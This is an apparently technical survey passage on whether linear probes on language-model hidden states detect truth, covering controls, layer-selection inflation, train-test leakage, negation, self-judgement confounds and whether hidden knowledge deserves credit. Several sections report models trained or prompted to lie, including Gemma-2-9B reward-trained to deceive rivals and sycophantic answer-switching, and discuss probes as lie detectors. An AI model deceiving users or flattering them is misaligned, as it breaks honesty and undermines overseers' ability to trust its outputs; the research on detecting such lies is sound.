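Another control keeps the probe and the labels but replaces the model's weights with random ones, which removes everything the model learned. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained four kinds of probe on hidden states from layer 12, using 70% of a set of statements about animal classes, and tested the probes on the other 30%.

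| Probe | AUC, random weights | AUC, trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Support vector machine (another linear classifier) | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Small neural network | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Class means | 0.58 | 1.0 |

This shows that the probes and labels didn't produce the separation on their own, at least for this topic and layer. The probes needed something that pretraining had added to the hidden states. But pretraining teaches a model many properties of a sentence, and a probe that detected how often an animal and a class occur together in text could show the same jump. The control also doesn't involve the model's stated answers, so the AUC of 1.0 isn't evidence of a gap.

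A control with random layers may not rule out even simple word cues, because those layers also scramble the words, and the last token's hidden state may retain too little of the earlier words for a probe to use. A classifier trained on the text itself would be a more direct test.

A probe on a network with random weights can still score well above chance. Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained network that kept ELMo's learned word vectors. A linear probe on it tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer, because the word itself usually indicates its part of speech. The two differed more in selectivity, which was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo.

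### Choosing the best layer

Trying a probe at many layers and reporting the best test score inflates the result. Suppose the probes at 32 layers each have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tests them all on the same 100 statements. Each score has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so if the scores varied independently, the best of the 32 would average about 79%. The real inflation is usually smaller because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states. The stated answer's score is inflated in the same way only if the researcher also picks the best prompt on the test set, as Khalil and Mourad did with their wordings.

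Choosing a probe's layer using the test data often inflates its measured performance only slightly in language models. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports an effect of 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the task. When Villuri and colleagues chose the layer using only the training structures, they chose layer 18 in all 30 rounds, and Qwen3-0.6B's AUC changed by at most 0.001. The effect can be larger in other kinds of models. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found an average inflation of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191 in models of brain recordings. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer appeared to beat the model's output only because the choice of layer used the test data. So layer selection probably can't explain a 20-point gap between a probe and a query, but it could explain a gap of one or two points.

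Choosing a probe's layer on the test set can inflate its score, so Gekhman and colleagues chose the layer on separate data. When there is too little data for that, researchers can use nested cross-validation, in which they set aside part of the data, choose the layer using only the rest, test once on the part set aside, and repeat with new splits. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses this method on 444 programming tasks. The layer chosen most often was chosen in only 16 of 50 splits, so the choice of layer can depend on which tasks are in the sample. The GPQA result for Gemma-3 4B is probably a little too high because that study selected its layers on the test set, as the paper acknowledges.

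### Facts shared between training and test sets

If the training set labels "Paris is the capital of France" as true, a probe may correctly classify a paraphrase in the test set because it was trained on that label. Its accuracy would then reflect information from the labels, which the model doesn't have when it answers.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) examines this problem in probes for detecting hallucinations, using a dataset with several questions about each scientist. A small neural network on Llama's hidden states scored 0.765 when no person appeared in both the training and test sets, and 0.904 when the questions were split at random. On Mistral, the score rose from 0.681 to 0.867. Some of the increase may be due to the random split also using a single test set instead of cross-validation. A second detection method's score on Llama rose only from 0.908 to 0.917.

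Overlap between training and test cases isn't always harmful. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), 68% of the test cases shared a rule with a training case, but the AUC was about the same without them (0.962) as with them (0.956).

Overlap between training and test data can even push a probe's accuracy below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) uses pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels. When a random split put one text from a pair in training and the other in the test set, the probe learned the first text's label and applied it to the second. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4% with this split, compared with 56% when pairs stayed together.

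*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on statements about cities, using only their surface features, labeled just 35% of the negated statements correctly. Each city-country pair it had memorized now had the opposite label.

This affects how to interpret other results from Bao and colleagues, who trained probes on simple statements and tested them on negated and combined versions of the same facts. Memorized pairs would lower the AUC on negations, so they can't explain why the base Llama-3.1-70B scored above 0.5 on five of six topics. But they would raise the AUC on statements joined with "and", which makes success there less convincing. Splitting the data by fact would remove both effects. Gekhman and colleagues did this by removing training questions about facts that appeared in the test set.

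### What the written answer gives away

When a model writes its own answer, a probe may predict correctness from features visible in the text. Villuri and colleagues tested this by having models write the conclusions of logical arguments instead of judging supplied ones. They compared probes on the hidden states with a classifier that used ten features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

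| How answers were marked | Ten visible features, AUC | Hidden states, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| AI judges, strict standard (4B model) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| AI judges, lenient standard (4B model) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

These AUCs measure transfer to new material. Adding the hidden states to the visible features didn't improve the predictions, because the bad answers were often fragments or half-finished conclusions, which can be recognized from the text alone.

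A separate problem was that longer answers were more likely to pass the keyword rule, which marked an answer correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference. A probe that detected length could therefore predict these marks without detecting correctness. Testing on new arguments wouldn't expose the mistake, because longer answers would be more likely to pass there too. When two AI judges replaced the keyword rule, the share of answers marked strictly correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, so at least 65% of the answers that had passed the keyword rule were wrong by the judges' strict standard.

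Villuri and colleagues also probed the models before they wrote anything. Four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, predicted success on new material better than any of the probes did.

They conclude that, without such controls, studies in which models write freely can't show that a model has hidden knowledge, though they don't claim that the hidden states contain nothing extra. The control seems essential for long answers, but it is less clear how much the problem affects the trivia results from Orgad and colleagues, where answers are often just a name and show fewer visible signs of failure.

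### Another model's hidden states

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly might only be detecting how hard the question is. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by trying to predict one model's success from another model's hidden states. They used the last token of the question, before any answer. The premium gap is

$$\text{AUC}(\text{own hidden states})-\text{AUC}(\text{best other model's hidden states})$$

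The main tests used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. On the full test sets, Llama and Qwen had essentially no premium gap. Gemma had a small one on factual questions, but its hidden states were usually also the best for predicting the other models' success, so the gap may exist only because they represent questions better.

Shared errors can hide information that is specific to one model. Any two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. If a probe could perfectly predict from Gemma's hidden states whether Gemma will be right, it would also predict whether Llama will be right on about 80 out of 100 factual questions, without any information about Llama, and would fail only on the 20 or so where the two models differ.

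Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong. Training on those questions alone would have let a probe learn to reverse the other model's signal. A model's own hidden states now gave better predictions than the other model's in all nine factual comparisons. The advantage was close to zero in early layers and appeared about 25 to 40% of the way through the network. On the maths problems there was still no advantage, and on GSM1K, a set of school maths problems, the other model's hidden states often gave better predictions.

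A plausible explanation is that models differ in the facts they store, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends mostly on the problem. But the factual advantage is small. When the test also included the larger Qwen-3-32B, Gemma's lead on TriviaQA was 0.034, or 6.8% of the gap between the other model's AUC and a perfect score. These figures imply an AUC of about 0.50 for the other model's hidden states and 0.53 for Gemma's own.

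The test also handicaps the other model's probe, because anything it has learned about that model's success now pushes its predictions in the wrong direction. A consistent premium gap is still evidence that hidden states contain something specific to each model, but the size of the gap may overstate how much a model's hidden states reveal about its own success.

Much of what these probes detect seems to be the model's familiarity with the people and things in a question. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to a list of its names and nouns and trained new probes on the hidden states for that list. On TriviaQA, the new probes kept 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing, even though the list no longer showed what the question was.

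## Does the probe read truth, or something that usually accompanies it?

Many probes seem to read a mixture of truth and properties that usually accompany it. A probe learns whatever separates the statements labelled true from those labelled false, and truth is seldom the only difference between them. True statements are often also more familiar, more likely to fit the prompt, and more likely to be ones the model would endorse. When a statement is true but lacks one of these properties, or is false but has it, probes have often classified it by that property instead of by its truth. Training on a wider range of examples has sometimes fixed this.

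### Why accuracy can't identify what a probe reads

In a training set of simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", a statement is true exactly when the city and country in it belong together. Labeling the statements by truth therefore gives the same labels as labeling them by whether the names match. The logistic regression loss depends only on the hidden states and the labels, so the researcher gets the same probe whether the aim was to detect truth or matching names.

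Testing on new statements of the same kind can't show whether the probe reads truth or matching names, because the two labels agree on those statements too. The test needs statements on which they differ, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false even though the names match.

The labels can produce a misleading result even if they don't agree perfectly. If they agree on 95% of the statements, a probe that detects only matching names will be 95% accurate. If the model's own answers are right 80% of the time, the probe would then show a gap of 15 percentage points without detecting truth.

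### Negation

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones.

*Truth is Universal* offers an explanation. When the data include both affirmative and negated statements, true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace. One direction in it tracks truth whether or not the statement contains "not". Along the other, true statements fall on one side if they are affirmative and on the opposite side if they are negated, and false statements do the reverse. A hypothetical hidden state with two numbers illustrates the effect on a probe. The first number is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 if the city is in the country named and −2 if it isn't, regardless of "not".

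| Statement | True? | Hidden state | Score along (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Ecuador | no | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Ecuador | yes | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | no | (−1, 2) | 3 |

A class-mean probe fitted to only the two affirmative statements has the direction (2, 4), which points the same way as (1, 2). It classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. A probe fitted to all four statements has the direction (2, 0), because the second number averages out, and it classifies all four correctly. *Truth is Universal* uses the same idea in its method, but learns the two directions separately. It reports that the subspace remained two-dimensional for statements joined with "and" or "or" and for statements in German, and that a similar subspace appears in several tuned models and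 in the base model LLaMA3-8B.

Which of the two directions is stronger depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) fitted probes at every layer of four instruction-tuned models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe fitted to affirmative city statements was nearly perfect on new ones from layer 4 onward. But between layers 4 and 10 its AUC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it ranked nearly every false one above nearly every true one. At layer 7, the direction that reverses for negated statements explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 0.1, close to the four-to-one ratio in the table. By layer 12, the layer analysed in *Truth is Universal*, each explained about 0.33. In later layers the general direction dominated, and the probe worked on negated statements too.

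Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. Choosing a layer by accuracy on affirmative statements is a problem in practice, because layer 4 looks as good as layer 20 by that measure.

The probe's failure on negations also seems to come from its training data rather than from the model. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the negated statements themselves, and its AUC was about as high as on the originals. They used a small neural network on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for this comparison.

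### The same statement under another prompt

Probes are usually applied to a bare statement, whereas a query includes a question about whether the statement is right. Poulis and colleagues compared hidden states from a prompt containing only "The city of Paris is in France." with those from a prompt that put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it.

For simple city statements, the truth directions from the two prompts were almost at right angles. This alone would be weak evidence that the internal states differ, since directions at right angles can both separate true statements from false ones. But probes fitted to the bare statements also lost much of their AUC at some layers when applied to the other prompt. Comparing a probe on bare statements with a query can therefore involve different internal states as well as different ways of reading them.

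Asking the model to judge a statement sometimes made truth directions more similar across tasks. At layer 25, a probe fitted to equations with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", transferred poorly to statements about cities when the prompt contained no question. Adding a question raised the average AUC for this transfer to 0.96.

Harder tasks still caused trouble. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe fitted to lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, whereas one fitted to the longer lists reached 0.82 there. Truth was at least partly decodable from the longer lists, but not along the direction that worked for the shorter ones. (A list of two allows a shortcut, because the model can check each city separately instead of counting.)

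All four models were instruction-tuned, and the study didn't compare the probes with the models' answers. Base models aren't trained to follow instructions, so they might respond less to being asked for a verdict.

### Familiar wording

"Paris is in France" resembles far more training text than "Paris is in Ecuador" does, so a probe could appear to detect truth when it is detecting how familiar a statement is. Marks and Tegmark showed that their probes weren't simply detecting the probability of the text, but a truth signal could still depend on familiar wording.

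Haller and colleagues tested this by making true and false statements look strange without meaning to change what they claimed. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged the word order to sound like Yoda, the *Star Wars* character. They measured strangeness by perplexity,

$$\exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\Big)$$

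where $u_1,\dots,u_N$ are the statement's tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, statements with low perplexity did contain phrases that were more common in those data.

They trained a new probe for each version of the text, so a drop in AUC couldn't come from applying an old probe to unfamiliar input. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, linear probes, small neural networks and P(True) all began with an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and all three got worse as perplexity rose. P(True) declined fastest, with a fitted slope of −0.64, against −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the neural network, so strange wording would tend to widen the gap between probe and output in this model. The pattern may not hold for larger models,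 because the neural-network probe declined much faster in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, while P(True) became slightly more robust with size.

Haller and colleagues interpret the declines as evidence that the models' knowledge is tied to superficial features of the text. That is possible, but typos can also destroy the information needed to judge a statement. If a typo garbles the name of an obscure city, the model may no longer be able to tell which city it is, however robust its knowledge of that city. Familiarity, measured by perplexity, also doesn't fully explain the declines, since translation hardly raised perplexity but lowered AUC more than that would predict. The machine translations could also have contained mistakes.

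A natural paraphrase would be a cleaner test than a typo. Haller and colleagues didn't use paraphrases because it is hard to automatically generate ones that keep the meaning but are unusual enough. Their main results also come from tuned models, and of the ten models, they list only OLMo 7B as a base model.

Text that models write themselves is even less like tidy factual sentences, and *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) found that classifiers had trouble generalizing to realistic text of this kind. The classifiers scored only about 0.41 to 0.65 at various layers of Llama and OPT models. This fits the lower accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on sentences that OPT-6.7B had written.

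### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with two labels must classify every statement as true or false, even statements whose truth the model has not learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this using statements about invented places, medicines and words. One was "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model could have learned to be true or false. They used 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, in both default and chat versions.

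The two-label probes could abstain. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, turned each probe's score into a set of plausible labels, and a statement counted as "neither" unless the set contained exactly one label. The probes still often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false. A probe with three labels did much better, especially a version that used the hidden states of every token in the statement instead of only the last. In some settings, the common two-label probes did worse than asking the model directly, although models tended to overuse one label in their answers.

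This makes a confident probe score harder to interpret. If the probe classifies "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false, the model may represent Bissau as being somewhere else, or it may not represent the city's location at all. The dataset's label can't distinguish between these cases because it is based only on where Bissau actually is.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also argue that truth and falsehood aren't opposites inside the models. They fitted one classifier to separate true statements from all others and another to separate false statements from all others, and the two classifiers' directions were not exact opposites. But adding a third class can produce this result even when truth and falsehood are exact opposites. Suppose true statements sit at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 3). The average of the false and invented positions is (−0.5, 1.5), so the class-mean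 direction for truth is (1.5, −1.5), and the same calculation gives (−1.5, −1.5) for falsehood. These two directions are at right angles, although the true and false statements lie on a single line through zero.

The better-supported conclusion is that invented statements differ from true and false ones in a way that a single true-false score doesn't capture. The probe may just be detecting made-up words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for things a model doesn't know. Obscure real facts would be a harder and more useful test, though it would be difficult to establish which ones a model has never learned.

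### The model's own verdict

Models tend to approve of correct answers and reject wrong ones, so a probe trained to detect correctness could learn to detect approval. This would undermine the probe's main use here, because the cases of interest are those where the model's verdict is wrong. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated correctness from approval in four instruction-tuned models.

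Each model answered maths problems and questions about which actor played a given character in a film. Lu sampled eight answers per question, kept the questions with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, and picked one of each. In a separate turn, Lu asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct, and it had to reply Yes or No. Lu kept a pair only if the probability of Yes, compared with No, was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for each answer, which gives four groups.

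| | Model accepts the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | A | B |
| **Wrong answer** | C | D |

For example, if a model outputs 197 for 14 × 14 and then gives Yes a probability of 0.86, the answer goes into group C.

The hidden state comes from the last token of the answer, before the model sees the question about it. Let $\mu_A$ be the average hidden state in group A, and so on. Comparing accepted correct answers with rejected wrong ones gives

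$$W_{\text{mix}}=\mu_A-\mu_D$$

Correctness and acceptance both change between these groups, so this direction mixes them. Lu separates it into a direction for the model's judgement and one for correctness:

$$W_{\text{judged}}=\tfrac12\big[(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(\mu_C-\mu_D)\big]$$

$$W_{\text{correct}}=\tfrac12\big[(\mu_A-\mu_C)+(\mu_B-\mu_D)\big]$$

Each bracketed difference in $W_{\text{judged}}$ compares accepted answers with rejected ones while holding correctness fixed, and each one in $W_{\text{correct}}$ compares correct answers with incorrect ones while holding acceptance fixed. The two directions add up to $W_{\text{mix}}$.

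The test compares groups B and C. A direction that tracks correctness should score B above C, and one that tracks the model's judgement should do the reverse. Lu fitted the directions on maths and tested them on films, then fitted them on films and tested them on maths. The table gives each direction's AUC for its intended property, averaged over layers between 40% and 80% of the network's depth.

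| Model | Judgement, maths → films | Correctness, maths → films | Judgement, films → maths | Correctness, films → maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The judgement direction always transferred better than chance. The correctness direction always scored below 0.5, so it tended to rank wrong answers the model accepted above correct answers the model rejected. The same pattern appeared on MMLU and a two-option version of *TruthfulQA*, in all 16 combinations of model, training subject and test. For transfer between maths and films, the pattern remained after adjusting for the answers' length and probability.

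An ordinary class-mean probe, fitted without using the model's judgements, had the same problem. It tended to score C higher than B in all eight transfers between maths and films, with AUCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

The experiment doesn't rule out that these models represent correctness separately from their own judgement. Suppose a correct answer adds (1, 1) to the hidden state and a wrong one subtracts it, while acceptance adds (3, 0) and rejection subtracts it. Then group B (correct but rejected) sits at (−2, 1) and group C (wrong but accepted) at (2, −1). $W_{\text{correct}}$ is (2, 2), exactly along the direction in which correctness moves the hidden state, but it scores B at −2 and C at 2, ranking the wrong answers above the correct ones. The second coordinate alone would separate correct answers from wrong ones perfectly.

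Logistic regression could cancel the effect of judgement here, as it did with famous places in the earlier example. Lu instead used differences between averages, and acknowledges that the study leaves out probes adapted to predict correctness on a particular task. But even when Lu fitted and tested $W_{\text{correct}}$ on the same subject, it ranked B and C correctly in only one of eight cases.

The sample is also unusual in how lopsided the models' verdicts are. Qwen2.5-7B accepted about three-quarters of the wrong maths answers, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected two-thirds of the correct film answers. A threshold offset could partly explain this, in which case a different cut-off would move many answers into other groups.

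Probes that read the model's judgement rather than truth probably can't explain every gap. Lu measures judgement by applying a cut-off to P(True), and a probe that only recovered P(True) should not do much better than P(True) itself. Gekhman and colleagues found that probes trained and tested on the same four relations did much better than P(True). Lu's result is a stronger warning about probes that transfer from one subject to another. The model's approval also transfers, so good transfer is weaker evidence of a general representation of truth than it appears.

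Whether this happens in base models is unknown. They can be poor at judging proposed answers, as the base Mistral-7B was on trivia when measured by P(True), so a probe may have less of a consistent judgement to detect.

### The answer the prompt calls for

When researchers train a probe on honest contexts, the true answer is usually also the expected one. Jayabahu (2026) shows in *The Truth Was Never Gone* how this can make a deceptive model appear to have stopped representing the truth.

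In Jayabahu's game, the prompt states a secret bit, either 0 or 1. The model should report it correctly to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same label, so a probe fitted there could be detecting either. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement "perfect aliasing". On rival trials, one label is always the reverse of the other. Reversing the labels turns every correctly ordered pair into a wrongly ordered one, so for the same probe

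$$\text{AUC}_{\text{prescribed}}=1-\text{AUC}_{\text{truth}}$$

An AUC of 0.1 for truth is therefore also an AUC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer. This score alone can't show that the truth has disappeared from the hidden states.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every test trial. A probe fitted to ally trials then had an AUC for truth of 0.006 at the last layer. A second probe, fitted to labelled ally and rival trials, scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding rival trials, but its score shows that truth was still decodable.

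Probes fitted to ally trials don't always follow the prescribed answer. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-fitted probes had AUCs for truth of 0.815 and 0.969. Small changes in the fitting prompt can also affect the result. On one set of rival trials with Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted under one prompt scored 0.080 and a probe fitted under another scored 0.986, though both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials.

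Since the prompt states the secret bit, the successful probes might only be reading a stored copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. For Gemma-2-9B with instructions to deceive, the probe fitted to both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 at a later layer. This is good evidence that the probe wasn't merely reading a copied token, although the model deceived less reliably in this version.

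Jayabahu uses "base model" for a model before the experiment's own reward training, and the prompts follow a chat format, so the results don't directly describe base models in the sense used here. The closest evidence comes from base models that Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned. Probes fitted to Alice's truthful contexts often still worked in Bob's contexts, though less reliably in later layers.

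For an ordinary base model, the likely continuation corresponds to the prescribed answer, and on plain facts it is usually also true. A probe trained only on such facts might follow the likely answer when a question invites a misconception. Adding some misconceptions to the training data, labelled by what is true, would at least penalize the probe for following the likely answer when it is false.

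### Is there a general truth direction?

A probe can transfer poorly even when the model has a truth direction that works for every kind of statement. In the negation example, the probe fitted to affirmative statements failed on negated ones, even though the first number showed whether each of the four statements was true. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that this is typical. They propose that models have some directions that track truth across many kinds of statement and others that track it for only one kind, and that training a probe on a single kind gives a blend of the two.

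Researchers wrote true and false statements of four kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds. A fifth set described ethical and unethical behaviour. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any of the five sets worked well on the others, but these probes were close to chance on two further datasets, with an AUC of about 0.55.

One dataset consisted of sycophantic lies. The model answered a science question without any context, then answered it again after a user with relevant expertise had endorsed an option. Ying and colleagues counted a switch to the user's option as a lie. In the other dataset, the model was told to pretend to be a dishonest person, and true statements counted as lies because they went against that instruction.

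Low scores on the second dataset are partly due to how Ying and colleagues defined a lie. Every label in it is the reverse of the statement's truth, so a perfect detector of literal truth would score 0. A probe trained on this dataset evidently learned something about literal truth with the sign flipped, since it scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds and reversing its answers would give 0.72.

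When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets, it did about as well on each as the best probe trained on that dataset alone. This shows that a single direction can separate the examples in every dataset, but it's weaker evidence that the model represents truth in one general way. Each hidden state has thousands of numbers, so a probe could add up several specialised directions that each work for one kind of statement and do little for others. A better test would be to leave one kind of statement out of training and then try the probe on it. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) provides some evidence of this kind for a general representation. According to Ying and colleagues, probes in that study lost about 25% accuracy on new data when trained on one dataset, but transferred well when trained on more than 40.

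Ying and colleagues also explain why two truth directions can look unrelated but transfer well. The ordinary cosine between two probes' weights counts every dimension equally, including thousands along which the hidden states hardly vary. They weighted the dimensions by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_1,w_2)=\frac{w_1^\top\Sigma w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top\Sigma w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top\Sigma w_2}}$$

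The correlation between two probes' scores on the test examples accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The near-right angles that Poulis and colleagues found between the directions for different prompts may therefore exaggerate how much those directions differ in practice.

The general direction doesn't seem to help the model give true answers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering along directions specific to one kind of statement raised the log-probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones by an average of 0.05, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 1.05. Steering along the general direction lowered this relative log-probability by 0.07. Both effects are small. The training data for the general direction also included sycophantic lies, which may be irrelevant to the plain factual questions tested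 here. Ying and colleagues suggest that such a direction might be useful for monitoring a model even if the model doesn't use it.

They compared base and post-trained models by training probes on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and testing them on sycophantic lies. The AUC was 0.74 for the base versions of both the 70-billion and the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but only 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, for the chat versions. The Qwen models showed a similar pattern. Post-training therefore seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods, so results from chat models may understate how far a truth direction generalises in a base model.

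I'd be cautious about interpreting the base models' scores, though. A base model that switches to the option a user has endorsed may be continuing the text plausibly, and its first answer may not have been a firm belief. Each model's dataset also came from its own changed answers, so the base and chat versions were probably tested on different examples. Even in the base models, the probes scored below 0.75, and detecting sycophantic answers reliably still required training on examples of them.

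## Should an evaluation credit knowledge that the outputs do not express?

If readers of an evaluation will rely on the model's answers, the evaluation should count only the knowledge those answers express. Unexpressed knowledge matters more to someone who wants to know what further training could bring out of a base model, but a fine-tuning experiment is better evidence for that than a probe.

### The case for crediting it

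The main argument for giving credit comes from cognitive science, which separates competence from performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. The two can differ, as when a student who knows the material panics and does badly, or one who doesn't know it cheats and does well.

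In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applied the distinction between performance and competence to machines, asking when their strange failures reflect a lack of capacity and when they are only superficial. Millière and Rathkopf complain that machine learning researchers mostly use the distinction in one direction, readily doubting that a high score shows competence but taking a low score as a sign of incompetence.

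There is also an argument from fairness. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) borrows the term "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhumans against an inflated picture of what humans can do. An evaluator who excuses people's slips of grammar but counts every slip by a model is making this mistake. (The same paper points out that one could also fix the problem by counting the human errors.)

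How well models compare with people can depend on the preparation each receives. In a study by Lakretz and colleagues, people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen later added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* makes the same point about benchmarks in general.

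Several things can lower a model's performance, including a lack of examples and too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe Huginn, an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. In one test, someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars had needed larger jars because something was too big. Huginn had to fill in what was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

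A third possibility is interference inside the network. Small transformers trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, can learn a general method for adding while memorized answers still cause errors on new sums. Accuracy on new sums rises once further training removes the memorized answers.

These cases are convincing, but they don't justify crediting a model with knowledge on the basis of a probe's accuracy. The nested-sentence and glow-stick cases are evidence of competence because the models eventually produced the right output. In the addition case, researchers had worked out the algorithm inside the network. A typical probe result includes neither a correct output nor an algorithm.

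Hu and Levy hold that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to strings. To test whether a model has learned that plural subjects take plural verbs, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". The researcher can also quote the phrase and ask the model which word is likely to come next, but this method also tests whether the model can report its own prediction, which is a separate skill.

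They compared direct string probabilities with answers to prompts on three Flan-T5 models and three from the GPT-3 family. At least five of the six had received post-training, so the results may not carry over to base models. The direct probabilities were usually the better guide, and the less a prompt resembled plain word prediction, the more weakly its results correlated with them. The prompts included no solved examples, which might have narrowed the difference. String probabilities are themselves outputs, so these results support reading the logits properly before turning to hidden states.

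### The case against crediting it

The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models, writing that their "behavior directly reflects their competence". Hu and Levy take his reasoning to be that the same weights and the same text always produce the same next-token probabilities. A person who makes a slip can correct it with more time, but rerunning a model on the same text doesn't correct its errors.

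They reply that models often correct their errors when the prompt includes examples or when they write out their reasoning first. That seems right, since four examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on the logic task from 50% to about 81% without changing its weights. But the reply relies on improved outputs, so a critic could accept it and still refuse to credit knowledge that no prompt brings out.

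There is also the practical objection that users receive only outputs. When Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct failed to flag a hazardous patient case, a hidden state that separated hazardous cases from benign ones would not have helped the patient.

A probe also adds information of its own through its labels. If evaluators credited a model with knowing whatever a trained classifier could extract, they would have to credit plain text with knowledge too. Choo and colleagues' text classifier sorted 86% of user requests correctly from their words and letter sequences, but that accuracy doesn't show that the text has knowledge. Evaluators should therefore credit a model only for what its hidden states add beyond such a baseline, and probably only if the model uses that information.

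### What would make a representation a belief?

With people, there is a way to find out what they believe without looking inside their heads. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe a bet in which someone announces a probability $x$ for a claim and receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if it is true and $1-x^2$ dollars if it is false. If the person's real confidence is $p$, the expected payment is

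$$p\big[1-(1-x)^2\big]+(1-p)\big[1-x^2\big]$$

If $p$ is the person's actual degree of belief and $x$ is the one they announce, the derivative of the expected payment with respect to $x$ is $2(p-x)$, so the expected payment is highest when they announce exactly $p$. This method doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not want it. But researchers have complete access to a model's internal states, so Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for beliefs there. They propose four standards, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

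The probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on LLaMA-2-13B, a base model, are a good test case because there is some evidence about each standard.

Accuracy means being mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. A probe trained on comparisons of numbers does well by this standard, since it was more than 95% accurate on the meanings of Spanish words. The standard covers only settled questions, not ones like whether humans have free will. Accuracy is also not enough by itself, because on settled questions "true" coincides with other properties, such as "true and easy to verify online". And if a probe labels a popular myth as true, the probe may have missed the model's belief, or the model may believe the myth.

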